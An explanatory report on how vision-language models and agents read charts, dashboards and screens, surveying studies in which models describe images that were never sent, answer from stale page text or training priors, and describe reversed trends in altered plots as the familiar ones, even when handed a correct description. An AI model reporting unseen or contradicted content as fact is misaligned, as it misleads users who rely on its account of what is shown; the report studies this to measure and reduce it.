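# Visual grounding failures in AI agents that read charts, dashboards and graphical user interfaces

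## What can an agent draw on when it is asked about a chart or screen?

A visual grounding failure is an error in which an AI system's answer about an image is not based on what the image shows. These failures also occur with photographs, but charts, dashboards and application windows are a special case because the system usually has more than the picture. A charting library draws a line chart from a table of numbers, and a browser draws a page from code. An AI agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools such as code, a browser or mouse clicks. It often has the numbers or code as well as the picture, so it can answer a question about the picture without using the picture.

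The user loses nothing when the image agrees with whatever else the agent draws on. When they disagree, the agent may report a number that is not on the screen as fluently as it would report the one that is. How this can happen depends partly on how these models receive an image and partly on what else they receive with it.

### How a model takes in an image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Its core is a language model, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Images must also reach the language model as vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to these models, describes the usual design, in which software first cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels. A second neural network, the vision encoder, then turns the patches into vectors. In a transformer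 encoder, each patch's vector also takes in information from the other patches, so the vector for the left half of a digit can reflect the right half.

A connecting layer then converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, this layer compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The visual tokens go into the model's context, the full sequence of tokens it can use when it writes. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), in the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors sit in the context like any other token, and the language model attends to image and text together as it produces its answer one token at a time.

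Nothing in this arrangement records where an answer came from. If the model writes "41", it has computed that answer from the whole sequence, and the answer looks the same whichever part of the sequence mattered most.

Converting pixels to tokens also compresses the image considerably. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Neighbouring patches are then averaged, which leaves 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, large enough to contain an entire axis label. A vector can hold a lot of detail about such a square, so the label is not necessarily lost, but the language model never has access to the pixels themselves.

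Resizing comes on top of that. In Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide to sending images to its Claude models, each patch is 28 by 28 pixels and the cost of an image in visual tokens is

⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A full-screen capture of 1920 by 1080 pixels comes to 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. Models in Anthropic's standard tier accept at most 1,568, so the image has to shrink to 1456 by 819 pixels first. A 4K capture, 3840 by 2160, shrinks to that same size, and lettering that was 12 pixels high ends up under 5. The high-resolution tier, which covers Claude 4.7 and later models, keeps the same lettering at about 8. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. For its GPT-6 Astra model the "high" detail setting reduces a 2048 by 2048 image to 1600 by 1600, while the "original" setting leaves it alone.

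Some models have no separate vision encoder. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) lists Fuyu-8B, NEO and Gemma4-12B as examples. In these models, as *From Pixels to Words* (2026) explains, a lightweight layer converts the image patches and the language model's own transformer does the remaining processing. As in models with an encoder, the image becomes tokens in the same sequence as the text.

### The data behind a chart and the text behind a page

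Charting libraries do not store a chart as a picture. They draw it from a specification, a structured file with the data values and the styling. In Vega-Lite, a widely used library, the file names the data, the type of mark (a bar, a line, a point) and the encoding, which assigns data fields to properties such as horizontal position or colour. A small line chart of open support tickets could look like this:

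```
{
  "data": {"values": [
    {"day": "Mon", "open": 35},
    {"day": "Tue", "open": 33},
    {"day": "Wed", "open": 38}
  ]},
  "mark": "line",
  "encoding": {
    "x": {"field": "day", "type": "ordinal"},
    "y": {"field": "open", "type": "quantitative"}
  }
}
```

The library adds the axes and scales by its own rules. An agent can look up Wednesday's value exactly if it has this file, but has to estimate it from the height of the line if it has only the picture. If an axis from 0 to 1,000 takes up 200 pixels, each pixel represents 5 units, so values of 612 and 614 can land on the same row of pixels. In *Beyond Pixels*, Lu, Shin and colleagues (2026) call the image "a static, lossy representation" for this reason, and have built agents that query the specification directly.

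However, the picture contains information that the file may lack. According to *The Figure Data Structure in Python*, the documentation of another charting library, Plotly, the drawing code fills in whatever the author left unspecified, including the range of an axis, when it draws the chart. A viewer can also hide a line by clicking its legend entry, even though the original file still lists that line. Whether two labels collide on the screen depends on the size of the window and the font, neither of which is in the Vega-Lite file above.

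Web pages have a similar layered structure. The browser converts a page's markup into a document object model (DOM), a tree of objects for all the elements, attributes and text. From the DOM it builds a second tree, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and other assistive software. *Accessibility tree*, an entry on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, lists four properties an object in this tree can have: a name, a description, a role (such as button, heading or list) and a state (such as checked or unchecked). This report uses "page structure" for either tree.

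Take a dashboard tile that displays the number of open tickets. In the DOM, written out as markup, it might be:

```
<div class="tile tile--kpi" id="t-open">
  <h3 class="tile__title">Open tickets</h3>
  <span class="tile__value">38</span>
</div>
```

An accessibility snapshot of the same tile, in the text format of the browser-automation tool Playwright, is shorter:

```
- heading "Open tickets" [level=3] [ref=e13]
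- text: "38"
```

In a screenshot, the tile is a white rectangle of perhaps 280 by 140 pixels, with a grey caption above two large digits. It would take up 10 × 5 = 50 visual tokens if it were cropped out and sent to Claude by itself. The markup and the snapshot contain the characters "3" and "8" as text, but in the screenshot the model has to recognise the digits from the shapes of dark pixels.

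On real pages the markup is much longer. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of running a commercial browser agent, describes a form field for "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines of accessibility snapshot. Agents rely on the tree in large part because it is so much shorter. Playwright's *Snapshots* explains that the version of the tool made for AI agents returns a text snapshot after most actions, and that the developer adds screenshots where visual context matters. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a tool that gives Claude access to the tree, the page's plain text and screenshots, and advises reading the tree first because it often uses fewer tokens. An agent on a web page may therefore have the text well before it has a screenshot, and for some questions it never requests one.

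This habit causes problems with charts. Many web applications draw their content onto a canvas, an area of the page that the browser treats as one flat image. Anthropic notes that the tree often has no useful node for such content, so the agent has to work from screenshots and coordinates. Vardanyan also lists charts among the elements that never appear in the snapshot, and adds that a snapshot may not show correctly which of two stacked elements is on top. So the tree can supply the heading above a chart and the number in the tile beside it, but not the lines in the chart.

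### What else is in the context

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark for web agents, allows four forms of observation: HTML, the accessibility tree, a screenshot, or a screenshot with marks that identify the elements. Besides the current observation, such an agent also has its own previous responses in its context and, in many systems, previous observations.

The developer decides how much of the past an agent keeps in its context. Vardanyan notes that standard browser tools keep every snapshot, so 20 actions on a page with a 10,000-token snapshot fill over 200,000 tokens. The agent can then have twenty versions of the same page in its context, and only the last could be current. Vardanyan's own agent keeps only the newest snapshot and carries facts forward in short notes that the model writes to itself, such as that an order went through and its number. This saves space, but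 the number in a note stays as it was when the model wrote it. Images can also remain available, as in conversations with Claude, where Anthropic says the model has access to every image from earlier turns.

Agents that write code have more to draw on. In the setup that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, the model writes a script, the developer's application runs it, and the output returns to the model's context as text or images. An agent that loads a spreadsheet, prints the first rows and plots a column already has the numbers in two places, the printed rows and the picture, before anyone asks about the plot. If it typed the values into the plotting script, it also has them there.

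Finally, an agent can draw on what its model learned in training. This gives the model a prior, meaning how likely it rates each possible answer before it processes the image. The prior is weak for the number of open tickets at some company, because the training data doesn't determine that number. It is much stronger for a chart of average global temperature since 1900, where a model could describe a rising line from the title alone.

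### Two meanings of "grounding"

Research on graphical user interfaces (GUIs) commonly uses "grounding" to mean the ability to find a named element on the screen and return its coordinates. This report calls that ability click localisation, which is a clearer name. Even when a model finds the right element, software can click in the wrong place if it doesn't convert the model's coordinates to screen coordinates. Claude, for example, returns coordinates in the resized image, so a point at x = 728 in the 1456-pixel-wide version of a full-screen capture corresponds to x = 960 on the user's 1920-pixel-wide screen.

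In this report, visual grounding means basing an answer about an image on what the image shows. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes how accurately an agent locates an element from where its belief about that element came from. An agent can get either one right and the other wrong. For example, it may click the exact centre of the ticket tile but report the number from the page text, or read the tile correctly from the screenshot but give coordinates that are 40 pixels off. Lu and colleagues use "grounded" more broadly, calling answers that come from the chart's data file "spec-grounded". Such answers may well be correct, but they are not visually grounded because they don't come from the image.

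### Perception, binding and source errors

Suppose the dashboard has two tiles side by side, "Open tickets" with the number 41 and "Closed today" with the number 57, and a user asks how many open tickets the screen shows.

A perception error occurs when the model fails to make out what is drawn. For example, it may answer 47 because it misread the second digit, which was small and blurred in the resized image. OpenAI warns developers about small text and about graphs whose series differ only in line style (solid, dashed or dotted).

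In a binding error, the model reads a label or value correctly but attaches it to the wrong line, point, bar or tile. In the tile example, the model answers 57 because it reads both numbers and both captions correctly but pairs them wrongly. Lu and colleagues guard against a similar error when they score a model's copy of a chart. They compare titles with titles and legend entries with legend entries, so that "right text, wrong place" does not earn full marks.

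A source error occurs when the model can read the image but answers from text, page structure, data or expectations that contradict it. For example, it answers 38 because an old snapshot of the page contains that number, even though the current screen shows a different one.

The definition of a source error has two conditions. The first is that the model can read the image. A single wrong answer does not establish this, because a model might happen to misread a blurred 41 as 38. Before calling the answer a source error, somebody has to check that the model gets 41 from the screenshot alone. The second condition is that the question is about the image. Zhang and colleagues define the correct answer as what a person would see on the screen. That rule is right for "what does the tile show?" but not obviously right for "how many tickets are open?", where a database query could be more current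 than the screen.

### A tile that shows 41

For example, suppose an agent opens the ticket dashboard at 9:00, when the tile shows 38. The agent takes an accessibility snapshot, downloads the list of tickets as a table with 38 rows, and writes itself the note "38 open tickets". At 9:02 three new tickets arrive and the page redraws the tile to show 41. The agent didn't cause this change, so no tool sends it a new snapshot. At 9:03 the user asks what the tile shows, and the application attaches a fresh screenshot to the question.

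| What the agent could answer from | Question at 9:01 | Question at 9:03 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh screenshot | 38 | 41 |
| Page text stored at 9:00 | 38 | 38 |
| Table loaded at 9:00 | 38 | 38 |
| The agent's own note | 38 | 38 |
| Chart specification, fetched again when the user asks | 38 | 41 |
| Prior | no firm number | no firm number |

Taking a new snapshot along with the screenshot would narrow the gap but not close it, because a counter on a live page can change between the two captures.

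If the user had asked at 9:01, the answer 38 would have been correct, but it would not have shown whether the model used the pixels or the structure. Zhang and colleagues write the model's belief as a function g(P, S) of the pixels P and the structure S. At 9:01 both inputs are 38, so g(38, 38) = 38 whether the model always copies the pixels or always copies the structure. The answer is equally likely under both hypotheses, so even a hundred such questions would leave their relative odds unchanged. An agent could get a perfect score on a test of dashboards in this state without using the screenshots.

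Asking the agent which source it used is also unreliable. A model generates a statement such as "According to the screenshot, 38 tickets are open" by the same computation as the rest of its output, and it can do so whether or not the screenshot influenced the answer. Zhang and colleagues have their models name the source they used, but base their main measures only on the answers.

At 9:03 the inputs differ, so the agent's answer helps identify its source. If the agent answers 38 but can read 41 from the screenshot alone, it got the number from another source, and the stored page text, the table and the note are equally plausible. If it answers 41, the number didn't come from any of those three. The screenshot is then the likely source, unless the agent also fetched the chart's specification again, which could have supplied the 41 too. To tell those two apart, a tester would have to change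 one without changing the other.

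## How many visual questions can be answered without the picture?

The simplest way to check whether a question needs its picture is to withhold the picture and see whether a model still answers correctly. Image-free accuracy is the share of visual questions that a model answers correctly without the images. On several widely used benchmarks, it is more than half the same models' accuracy with the images.

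Much of the evidence comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), a Stanford study. Its benchmarks cover medicine and general knowledge but not charts. Charts allow a second shortcut, because the values are often printed next to the bars.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about nonexistent images, ten in each of 20 categories. One is about the licence plate number shown, and others are about chest X-rays, circuit diagrams or satellite views. The researchers sent the questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants, without an image or any mention that one was missing. GPT-5 also judged the responses, counting a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

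On average, the models produced mirages, answering as if they could see a missing image, for more than 60% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, BYR 3342. Asked about the language of a newspaper, it answered Spanish in one configuration and Chinese in another, and cited headlines or phrases each time. When the prompt also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in such tests, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. The companies' chat applications acknowledged the missing image more often, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt brought the mirages back.

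A mirage is not a source error, since there is no image for the answer to contradict, but it still matters for agents. Asadi and colleagues point out that an image can fail to upload or get lost between parts of a larger system, and the model may then describe it anyway.

### The mirage score

The same study also measured how often models are right without images. It defines the mirage score as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

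For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without seeing any images. With the images, it answered 61.5% correctly, so its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5 = 71%.

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on three medical benchmarks and three general ones covering academic subjects and video. The models' mirage scores averaged 70 to 80%, and benchmark averages ranged from 60 to 99%. In all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them.

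The mirage score does not correct for luck. MicroVQA has options A to E, so random guessing would get about 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from GPT-5.1's accuracy both with and without images lowers its mirage score from 71% to 57%. Luck matters more in VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark with yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 75% there with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%. Even so, GPT-5.1's 43.8% on MicroVQA without images is far above what it could get by luck.

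To test how well a model can answer benchmark questions from their wording alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only version of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, this model beat all the frontier models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original Qwen model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers earlier, and the trained model must have learned patterns in how the questions and options are written. This shows that a model can pass the test without X-rays, but not that the frontier models passed it that way.

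### Guessing and assuming

Test designers often look for such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when the prompt told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its score with that prompt was lower in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

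They interpret this to mean that the model responds more conservatively when told to guess, and uses subtler patterns in the questions when it isn't. The comparison covers only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for written reasons, which might have affected accuracy. But if the result holds more widely, the usual check misses some questions that models can answer without the picture.

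### Filtering the benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Every candidate model first takes the benchmark without images. The tester then removes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The tester can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and discard any others that it answers correctly.

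With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as candidates, B-Clean removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 75% in MMMU-Pro and 74% in MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

The models probably answered some of the removed questions correctly by luck. If three models each chose at random among five options, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a benchmark even if the wording of its questions contained no clues to the answers.

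The questions that remain after filtering are not a representative sample. All the models got them wrong without the image, so they probably include many whose wording suggests a wrong answer. On the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the candidate models with each other.

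On MMMU-Pro, by contrast, the three models scored 67 to 73% with images on the 428 remaining questions, all of which they had got wrong without the images. These questions have four options, so lucky guesses can't explain scores this high, and the models must have used the images.

### Why training allows it, and newer results

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace mirages to the way these models learn. Standard training penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the average penalty for the best possible model that ignores images is only I(A; V | Q) higher than for the best model that uses them, where I(A; V | Q) is the information that the image (V) adds about the answer (A) once the question (Q) is known.

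Suppose a question has two possible answers and the image always shows which is right. If the text makes both equally likely, ignoring the image adds 1 bit to the model's average loss. If the text already makes one answer 95% likely, ignoring the image adds only 0.29 bits, so training favours using the image much less strongly. Ordinary training data also lack blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer when it is given one.

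Ahmed and colleagues tested this account on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it questions paired with blank images or images from other questions. The model answered 44.7% of these questions as if the image were the right one. Further training on questions with their correct images raised this rate to 96.4%. When they added blank and wrong images to the training data, with refusals as the correct responses, the rate fell to 6.1%.

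A fuller version of this training reduced the mirage rate in all ten open models tested, from between 45 and 88% to between 3 and 18%. But the trained models also refuse some valid questions. In four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in random seed, the refusal rate on valid images ranged from 3.5 to 25%. Larger models do somewhat better without special training. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the mirage rate was 45% at 7 billion parameters and 28% at 72 billion.

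After training, the hardest cases were wrong images of the expected type, such as another patient's X-ray. The four runs still produced mirages for 24% of these on average, compared with 0.4% of blank images. Ahmed and colleagues give stale screenshots as a practical example of a wrong image. An old screenshot of the ticket dashboard would be even harder to catch, because it shows the tile the user asked about.

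The same study, from October 2026, also tested models without images on questions from ten domains, including documents, text in photographs and medical images. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models accessed through APIs answered correctly without the image. Having the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain, so we can infer little about charts from the medical results.

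### Text printed in the chart

Some chart questions can also be answered without the chart. In *Charts Are Beyond Pixels* (2026), withholding the image lowered the average accuracy of seven models by 10 to 26 percentage points, though they still scored 78 to 92% on one of the tasks. But a question's wording rarely reveals a specific value, such as the height of Wednesday's bar. In many test charts, such values are printed above the bars.

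*EncQA* (Mukherjee, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark developed at Apple, also examined the 1,250 human-written test questions in ChartQA, then the most widely used test of chart understanding. It found that 81% could be answered from text in the image, without judging the length, position or colour of anything. Two of the researchers drew up guidelines from about 50 examples, and one of them then classified all the questions, so the figure relies mostly on one person's judgement. It also doesn't show how often models actually answer from the text alone.

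Reading a value printed on a chart is a different shortcut from answering without the image. Suppose a bar chart of open tickets has "38" printed above Wednesday's bar. A model without the chart can only guess the number, but a model that reads the label bases its answer on the image, so the answer is visually grounded. Reading the label is also the best way to answer, because it gives the exact number rather than an estimate from the axis.

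The problem is only with what the test measures. A model could get this question right and still be unable to estimate the height of an unlabelled bar. *In-Depth and In-Breadth* (2025) notes that most ChartQA images have printed values, while real-world charts may not.

### Removing the printed values

Several groups have removed the printed values from charts and asked the same questions again to measure how well models judge bars and lines. *Socratic Chart* (Ji and Wang, 2025) did this with ChartQA. *ChartR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used four altered versions of each of 200 charts: one blurred, one with added noise, one with a watermark and one without the printed values.

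| Study | Model | Correct with printed values | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Wang | GPT-4V | 78.4% | 40.8% |
| Ji and Wang | GPT-4o | 85.7% | 50.0% |
| Ji and Wang | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 87.2% | 37.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.5% | 44.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.0% | 46.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | InternVL3.5-8B | 56.5% | 38.0% |

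(Ji and Wang list the scores without printed values and the size of each drop. The scores with printed values are the sums of the two. Their abstract mentions a drop of "up to 30%", but the drops in their results are 36 to 50 percentage points.)

Six of the seven models lost between 18 and 50 points. The seventh, GPT-5 mini, lost only 4.5, so even in 2025 not every vision-language model depended heavily on printed values.

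Editing a chart can also cause errors for other reasons. Ji and Wang found that GPT-4o's score fell 14.2 points when they stretched the charts horizontally or vertically, even though this left the values unchanged. In ChartR, however, blur, noise and watermarks each lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by at most 5 points, while removing the values lowered it by 46. For that model, the missing values are clearly the main cause of the 46-point drop.

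In a pilot experiment for *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) drew each of 50 Vega-Lite charts twice, once with data labels and once without, instead of editing images. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to fill in a table of the values. Its average error was 1.3% with labels and 7.2% without. When they asked for one value at a time, the errors were 1.8% and 7.4%.

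An average error of 7% is compatible with a fall in accuracy from 90.5% to 44.5%, because both accuracy tests accept a number only if it is within 5% of the true value. If a bar stands for 200, an answer of 214 is 7% too high and counts as wrong, even though the model may have looked at the right bar and estimated its height roughly. People would also lose precision without the labels, so these drops do not show how models compare with people.

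### Was a guessable question actually guessed?

The main objection to image-free tests is that they don't show whether a model uses an image when it has one. Somebody who knows that Christmas is on 25 December may still read the date from a calendar. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of MicroVQA questions correctly without images, but it could in principle have used the images for all of those questions when it had them. Asadi and colleagues accept this, writing that they "do not claim that models never use images". A single response doesn't settle the matter either, because *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a mirage that occurs with an image present is not directly observable from the output.

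Keeping the question and changing the picture is more informative. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) converted the charts for 440 questions from three benchmarks into plotting code, then generated ten new charts with different data for each question and calculated the new answers. A model that answers from memory or from the wording of the question should repeat its old answer.

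They looked at the cases where a model had answered the original question correctly, and called its answer to a new chart stale if it repeated the original answer and was wrong. These are the averages for nine proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Benchmark | Correct new answer | Stale answer | Different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| CharXiv (scientific figures) | 72.6% | 6.0% | 21.4% |
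| ChartMuseum (varied real-world charts) | 57.9% | 9.4% | 32.7% |

The objection is therefore largely right for ChartQA. The answers nearly always changed when the chart did, so these models were using the image, though they may have been reading mostly its printed text. On ChartMuseum, models adapted best to new data when the answer was in explicit text, and did worse when it depended on the drawn marks.

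The six open models gave stale answers more often, with rates from 2.3% on ChartQA to 15.8% on ChartMuseum. These rates miss cases where the new data leave the correct answer unchanged, because a model that ignores the chart is still counted as correct.

However, when a model repeats its old answer after a chart has changed, that doesn't prove it ignored the new chart. One ChartMuseum question asks which "time waster" lasts longest in a chart of activities over a lifetime. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "Watching TV" for the original chart, then gave the same answer for a new version, where it was wrong. Its second explanation contained claims that fitted the original chart better than the new one. Jiang and colleagues consider this consistent with memorisation, but the two charts had a similar overall shape, so the model might have misread the new one.

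## Do models report what a plot shows or what they expect it to show?

When an agent plots data that contradict a familiar pattern, it may describe either what the plot shows or the pattern it expects. In late 2025, the leading models nearly always described the expected pattern if the data came from a famous dataset. By June 2026, the best model described the plot correctly about three-quarters of the time.

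Most of the evidence comes from bluffbench, a test by Posit, which makes data analysis software and sells an AI assistant for the same work. Jiang and colleagues gave charts new data to see whether models' answers would change. Posit's test is harder because its new data contradict what a model probably learned in training.

### A plot of horsepower and fuel economy

The dataset mtcars comes with the programming language R and lists 32 cars from the early 1970s. The more powerful cars travel fewer miles per gallon, and the correlation between the two columns is about −0.78. (A correlation of −1 means that all the points lie on a falling line, and +1 that they lie on a rising one.) Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, replaced each car's horsepower with the highest value in the dataset, 335, minus the car's own value. Four of the cars change like this:

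| Car | Miles per gallon | True horsepower | Altered horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Civic | 30.4 | 52 | 283 |
| Mazda RX4 | 21.0 | 110 | 225 |
| Lincoln Continental | 10.4 | 215 | 120 |
| Maserati Bora | 15.0 | 335 | 0 |

This reverses the order of the cars along the horsepower axis but keeps the distances between them, so the correlation changes from about −0.78 to about +0.78. The plot now rises from left to right and shows a Maserati at zero horsepower.

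The model is not told that the data has been altered. On the homepage of Posit's *bluffbench*, the user's request is "plot mpg vs hp in `mtcars` and tell me what you see." The model writes the plotting code, a tool runs it on the altered data, and the plot is added to the model's context. The model has no other tools, so it can't look up the altered numbers in a table.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a falling trend. GPT-5 called it a "clear negative association", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it strong.

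### Famous datasets and invented ones

The first version of the test used 11 famous datasets altered in this way, including diamonds (gem prices and sizes) and iris (flower measurements). Couch and Altman ran each model on each dataset three times, so each model gave 33 responses.

They also invented 13 datasets whose names suggest a relationship that the data do not have. A model can't have memorised these datasets, but their names can still lead it to expect a pattern. One dataset contains weekly study hours and exam scores. In the code on the *bluffbench* homepage, 75 students study for between 2 and 35 hours each, and their scores vary randomly around 62. Students who study for 20 to 25 hours get 28 extra points. The plot is a flat cloud of points with one block far above the rest, whereas most people would expect a gentle rise.

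All three models mentioned the raised block in the responses that Couch and Altman quote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added that more study goes with slightly better scores on average. This sounds like the model's prior expectation, but it may also be true of the data. The block lies slightly to the right of the middle of the range, so the code produces data with an average correlation of about +0.16. Such responses are harder to grade than responses about a reversed trend. According to the *bluffbench* README, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses in all evaluations by comparing each one with a written description of what an accurate response should contain.

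Posit later added a third set of plots, with neutral names such as "df", "x" and "y", to measure how well models read plots when they have little reason to expect anything. Posit (2026) gives the ranges for the three November models in a newsletter:

| Data | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Famous datasets, altered | under 10% |
| Invented datasets, suggestive names | 50–65% |
| Neutral names | 67–85% |

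Poor reading alone cannot explain the low score on the famous datasets. A model that could not read the plot and guessed "rising" or "falling" at random would be right about half the time on a reversed trend. An error rate above 90% means that something biases the model toward the wrong answer.

The result for the invented datasets is less clear. The best score on them, 65%, is close to the worst score on neutral plots, 67%, so ordinary misreading could account for many of the failures. The two sets of plots also differ in both shape and labels. A cleaner comparison would show models the same study-hours plot twice, once with its real labels and once with "x" and "y".

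### Could the models read the plots?

In January 2026, the same two researchers tried to find the cause (Altman and Couch, *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*). They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models the neutral plots in two ways, first by having the models write the plotting code as usual, and then by supplying only the images.

| Model | Neutral plots, model writes the code | Image only |
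|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |

These models could therefore recognise rising, falling and curved patterns. But when the researchers reversed the diamonds data so that larger stones cost less, none of the models ever reported the reversal. Claude Opus 4.5 described "a strong positive relationship" between size and price.

A model that reads a neutral plot correctly may still be unable to read the altered diamonds plot, which has different points and labels. Altman and Couch found better evidence that it can when they tried to fix the problem. They gave each plot to a second copy of the same model, which could not see the conversation and was told to ignore axis labels and outside knowledge. This copy correctly described the trend in the altered diamonds plot as falling. The main model received that description and still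 reported a rising trend.

That case meets both conditions for a source error. The request was about the picture, and the same model could read it when it worked from the image alone. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the test, because Altman and Couch call the second model's descriptions "relatively accurate" without giving a percentage.

Posit explains that the main model received only text in this arrangement. The model had a correct description in plain words but wrote something that contradicted it, so the problem was not only visual.

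Doubting a surprising plot can be reasonable. Suppose a reader gets the direction of a trend right 99% of the time, and someone has tampered with one in 10,000 copies of the diamonds data. If the trend appears to fall, the reader has almost certainly misread an ordinary copy and should still believe that larger diamonds cost more. But the user asked what the plot shows, and the reader could mention the apparent fall and look again. The models' responses contained no such doubt.

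### Attempts to correct the descriptions

Posit tried several remedies between November and January. None of them solved the problem for the famous datasets.

The simplest fix Couch and Altman tried was telling the models to look at the plot and set aside prior knowledge, which made little difference. In a version of the article from later that month, they report that changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the description of the plotting tool also made little difference.

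Altman and Couch next had the model write a memo before answering. It had to describe only the plot's visual elements, as if it knew nothing about the subject, and then give an interpretation, which could draw on any prior knowledge. The memo raised accuracy on the invented datasets to 92%, the best result of any remedy, but did not help on the famous ones. Combining it with extended thinking, which let Claude Opus 4.5 write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, also helped only on the invented datasets. In Posit's chart of these experiments, no remedy raises Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the famous datasets above about 10%.

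The second model's description was usually doubted or had no effect, as the diamonds example shows. Altman and Couch then used a feature of Claude models that lets a developer write the beginning of the model's response. They put the correct description there, so the model had to continue as though it had written the description itself. Scores went up, but mostly because the grader gave credit for the inserted text. The model's continuation still largely disregarded the description.

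A model with no conversation history did describe plots fairly accurately when told to ignore the labels, but Altman and Couch reject this as a general solution because analysis depends on labels. In the altered mtcars plot, for example, a point at the left edge is an obvious sign that something is wrong with the data only if the label shows that it represents a car with zero horsepower.

According to Altman and Couch, the model is also more likely to describe the plot correctly when told that somebody has modified the data. This doesn't help a user who is relying on the agent to find the modification.

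### Extra legs and extra stripes

Altman and Couch compare their results with an earlier study, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), in which Vo, Dang and colleagues altered familiar images and asked models to count something in them. They added a third leg to a chicken, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to a chessboard. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

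Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the original images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar number. One of the seven tasks raises the average accuracy because it consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 50.87%, about what guessing would give. The average for the other six tasks was 11.4%.

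A model can answer "three" for the Adidas logo from memory, so the perfect score on the originals does not show that the models can count. The originals are control items, on which this shortcut gives the right answer, and the altered images are the conflict items. Low accuracy on the altered images could mean that the models followed their priors, could not count, or both.

To separate these, Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background of each altered image, which leaves fewer clues to what the object is. The average results for the five models were:

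| Answer | With background | Without background |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.05% | 38.14% |
| The familiar number | 75.70% | 35.12% |
| Another wrong answer | 7.25% | 26.74% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.)

Answers that matched the familiar number fell by more than half, so recognising the object clearly hurts accuracy. But only about half of the answers that stopped matching it became correct. The rest became other mistakes, which suggests that many of these models could not count the elements reliably even when their priors mattered less.

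Further experiments point to both causes. Writing the brand name on the altered image lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. A simple classifier using the output of vision encoders reached 95.26% on the leg-counting task, so the encoders had kept the information about the legs. Asking models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image helped slightly, but showing them examples of other altered animals did not.

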